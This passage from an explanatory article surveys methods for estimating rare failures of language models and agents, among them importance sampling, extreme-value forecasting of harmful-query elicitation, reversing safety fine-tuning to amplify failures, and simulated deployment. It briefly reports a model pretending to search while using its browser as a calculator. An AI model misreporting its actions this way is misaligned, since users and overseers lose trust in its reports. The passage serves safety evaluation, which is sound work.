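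The result depends on that estimate. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash had the same success rates at a real airline as in the airline tasks, 72% with ordinary customers and 34% with difficult ones. It would succeed with about 71% of all customers if 2% were difficult, and about 64% if 20% were. If GPT-5.2 plays the difficult customers more realistically than Gemini does, the 34% should be 56%.

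## Estimating rare failures of language models

Weighting success rates by frequency works for failures that a few hundred test tasks can reveal. But popular language models answer billions of queries, so a failure that occurs once in a million answers still happens often, and an ordinary test will probably miss it. Researchers have therefore begun to adapt rare-event simulation to language models. A rare failure can come from an unusual query or from chance, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random.

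### Rare outputs on random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied unusual inputs. They removed the randomness from three small language models by always taking the model's top choice for the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. They then estimated

P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D,

where D is a precisely specified distribution of inputs, M(x) is the token that the model outputs on input x, and t is a chosen target token. This is a failure probability in which outputting t counts as the failure.

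"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares estimation methods on eight input distributions that draw each token independently, for example from common English words or fragments of Python code. The true probabilities come from running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. The comparison uses only target output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method gets roughly 65,000 model runs. With that budget, plain sampling would usually miss the target.

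**Importance sampling.** The search favours inputs that raise the target's *logit*, the score by which the model ranks possible next tokens, and importance weights correct for this. In the simpler version, each input token becomes more likely if it tends to raise the target's logit. This version can't learn that two tokens matter only in combination. A second version takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and visits each input x with a probability proportional to

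b(x) × exp(logit of t on x / T),

where b is the base probability and a smaller T favours high logits more strongly.

**Activation extrapolation** estimates the probability of a rare output without searching for an input that causes it. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the final activations, from which the model computes its logits. Wu and Hilton split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs therefore give 4.3 billion artificial samples, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit.

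The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the mean squared errors on a logarithmic scale. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 5.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 13 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4 | 7 |
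| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

These errors are probably lower than a tester would get with a real model. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other targets, and for plain sampling they used the best constant guess. Such a tester would not have known probabilities for making these adjustments.

Recombining activations did worse than importance sampling even with many more runs, because uncorrelated parts are not always independent. Wu and Hilton still see a use for the approach. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, for example, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* similarly argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search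 thoroughly, so methods that need an example of a failure can miss catastrophic ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no example of the rarest targets and so estimates their probability as zero, while recombining activations tends to overestimate it.

The base distribution in these experiments is exact, but it doesn't resemble real use, since people don't send models random strings of tokens. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that worrying behaviours usually span many tokens.

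### From 1,000 queries to 100,000

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with readable queries and much larger models. They measure each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of one in a million will almost certainly pass a test, but its p still helps to predict how bad the worst query in a larger set will be. The forecast takes four steps:

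1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores among the m sampled queries. The share of queries that score at least as high as the i-th highest is i/m.
3. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

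(The paper's formula has the wrong sign in front of b.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the upper ends of many distributions resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries the highest p is 10⁻⁴, the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶, and all ten points lie on a line. Then a is −5.68 and b is −19.5.

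| Queries | Score Q(n) | Forecast p of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the sample) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see no failures. Yet among 100,000 queries, the model would fail on the worst one about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed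 by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 answers, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one exact sentence, because its probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. A model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but so few samples are only enough to measure fairly large probabilities.

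*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the method overestimates risk on average for most practical sample sizes, but can badly underestimate it when the sample misses a rare, dangerous kind of query. The paper demonstrates this with an agent that crosses a grid, where about 0.15% of layouts are full of traps. A sample of 100 layouts has an 86% chance of containing none of these, and a line fitted only to safe layouts cannot predict the failures they cause. A sample of 2,000 layouts would contain about three.

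Schwarzer and Niekum then trained agents to make the forecasts more accurate. At first, this often made models more predictable by making them fail more. After Schwarzer and Niekum blocked changes that increased risk, the agent's worst regret on new layouts fell to less than a third of its original value.

### Rare answers to a fixed prompt

A prompt that nearly always gets a safe answer can still get a harmful one once in 100,000 attempts. To estimate such a rate, several methods sample from a less safe version of the model and then correct for the difference between the two versions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates the less safe version by altering the model's activations. This method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

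Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model fine-tuned to avoid a failure. In their main example, the model must write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. The model typically has no failures in 2,000 attempts, which shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.15%.

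ALE reverses the effect of the fine-tuning. At each token, it samples from

log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_tuned) − log Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original model, and higher values usually give an even less safe one. At α = 4.5, the example model failed in 124 of 1,024 attempts. From the token probabilities of those failures, ALE calculates how quickly the failure rate changes with α, and extrapolates back to −1. Across 41 tests, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of directly measured rates.

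ALE needs both models' full token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Reversing the fine-tuning may also make one kind of failure common while leaving others rare. On longer code, this caused some large errors when Reichherzer and colleagues used importance weights instead of extrapolation.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use a method that doesn't require an unsafe version of the model. Much like splitting, it repeatedly shifts its samples towards partial answers that look more likely to end in failure.

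All these methods estimate the chance of failure on a single prompt, so an overall failure rate also requires a base distribution of prompts.

### Past conversations as a base distribution

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct a base distribution by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. They then use splitting to estimate how often models respond with extremely long answers. The estimates changed substantially when they built the prompts from a different model's vocabulary. They warn that the estimates do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

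In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled real conversations with OpenAI's previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those measured after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was about a factor of 20. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies in which the model would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the measured rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live product, not from changes in what users asked.

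Williams and colleagues also made predictions from prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Among behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, these hard prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for simulated deployment. This is direct evidence that scores on deliberately hard prompts can be poor predictors of behaviour in ordinary use, although it covers only a few categories of harmful content. For GPT-5.4, simulated deployment was no better overall than assuming that no rate would change.

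Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data.

Randomly sampling conversations provides little information about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimated failure rate for this, as testers do with dangerous traffic.

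### When users adapt

Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, and they did not test what happens when users adapt. Suppose one query in a million uses a prompt that gets a harmful answer 10% of the time. That prompt causes one failure per 10 million answers. If people share it online and its share grows to one query in 1,000, it causes one failure per 10,000 answers, although the model hasn't changed.

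An evaluator can update the weights only for known queries, which leaves out any that people have yet to invent. Ordinary use also shifts, because people give more capable models new kinds of work. In OpenAI's data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this.

### From single answers to agents

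An agent that uses tools has many chances to fail during a task. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious damage, a task with 200 actions has about a 0.2% chance. The probability of one exact sentence is no longer useful for estimating this risk, because an agent can delete the same database through many different sequences of commands.

Importance weights are even harder to keep stable for language models than for traffic simulations, because a run can contain thousands of tokens. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained an altered version of the model to make failures more common while keeping the importance weights stable. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but for specified features of text from two small models, not for agents with tools.

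Splitting needs a score for unfinished runs. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal score is the probability that the run will eventually fail, but before the first token, that probability is what the tester is trying to estimate.

The tester also has to reproduce the agent's surroundings, such as files, databases and websites, without letting an unreleased model damage live systems. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. When a second model compared real and simulated runs, it at first mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access. The result is encouraging for common behaviour, but a simulator could still fail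 to reproduce the unusual tool error that triggers a rare failure.

### The records needed to weight hard tasks

To weight a hardened benchmark by real use, an evaluator would need a random sample of all agent sessions, including uneventful ones.

| Record for each session | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The request and the user's later messages | How often users are vague, mistaken or dishonest |
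| The tools, permissions, and contents of files or databases | Which benchmark tasks resemble real ones |
| Tool errors and delays | How often the agent has to recover from a problem |
| The date and the model used | Whether use is changing |

The evaluator needs the frequencies of combinations of task parameters, because dishonest customers may also make more complicated requests. Estimating the frequency of a combination that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, with a relative error of 10%, takes about 10 million sessions.

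Someone also has to label those sessions, probably with another language model. If a task makes up 0.1% of sessions and the labelling model wrongly assigns that task to 1% of the others, the task will appear about eleven times as common as it is. People would need to check a sample of the labels to correct this.

The logs also have gaps. Williams and colleagues' chat data left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and software that connects directly to the models. An evaluator who weighted agent tasks by that data would miss many of the settings in which companies use agents.
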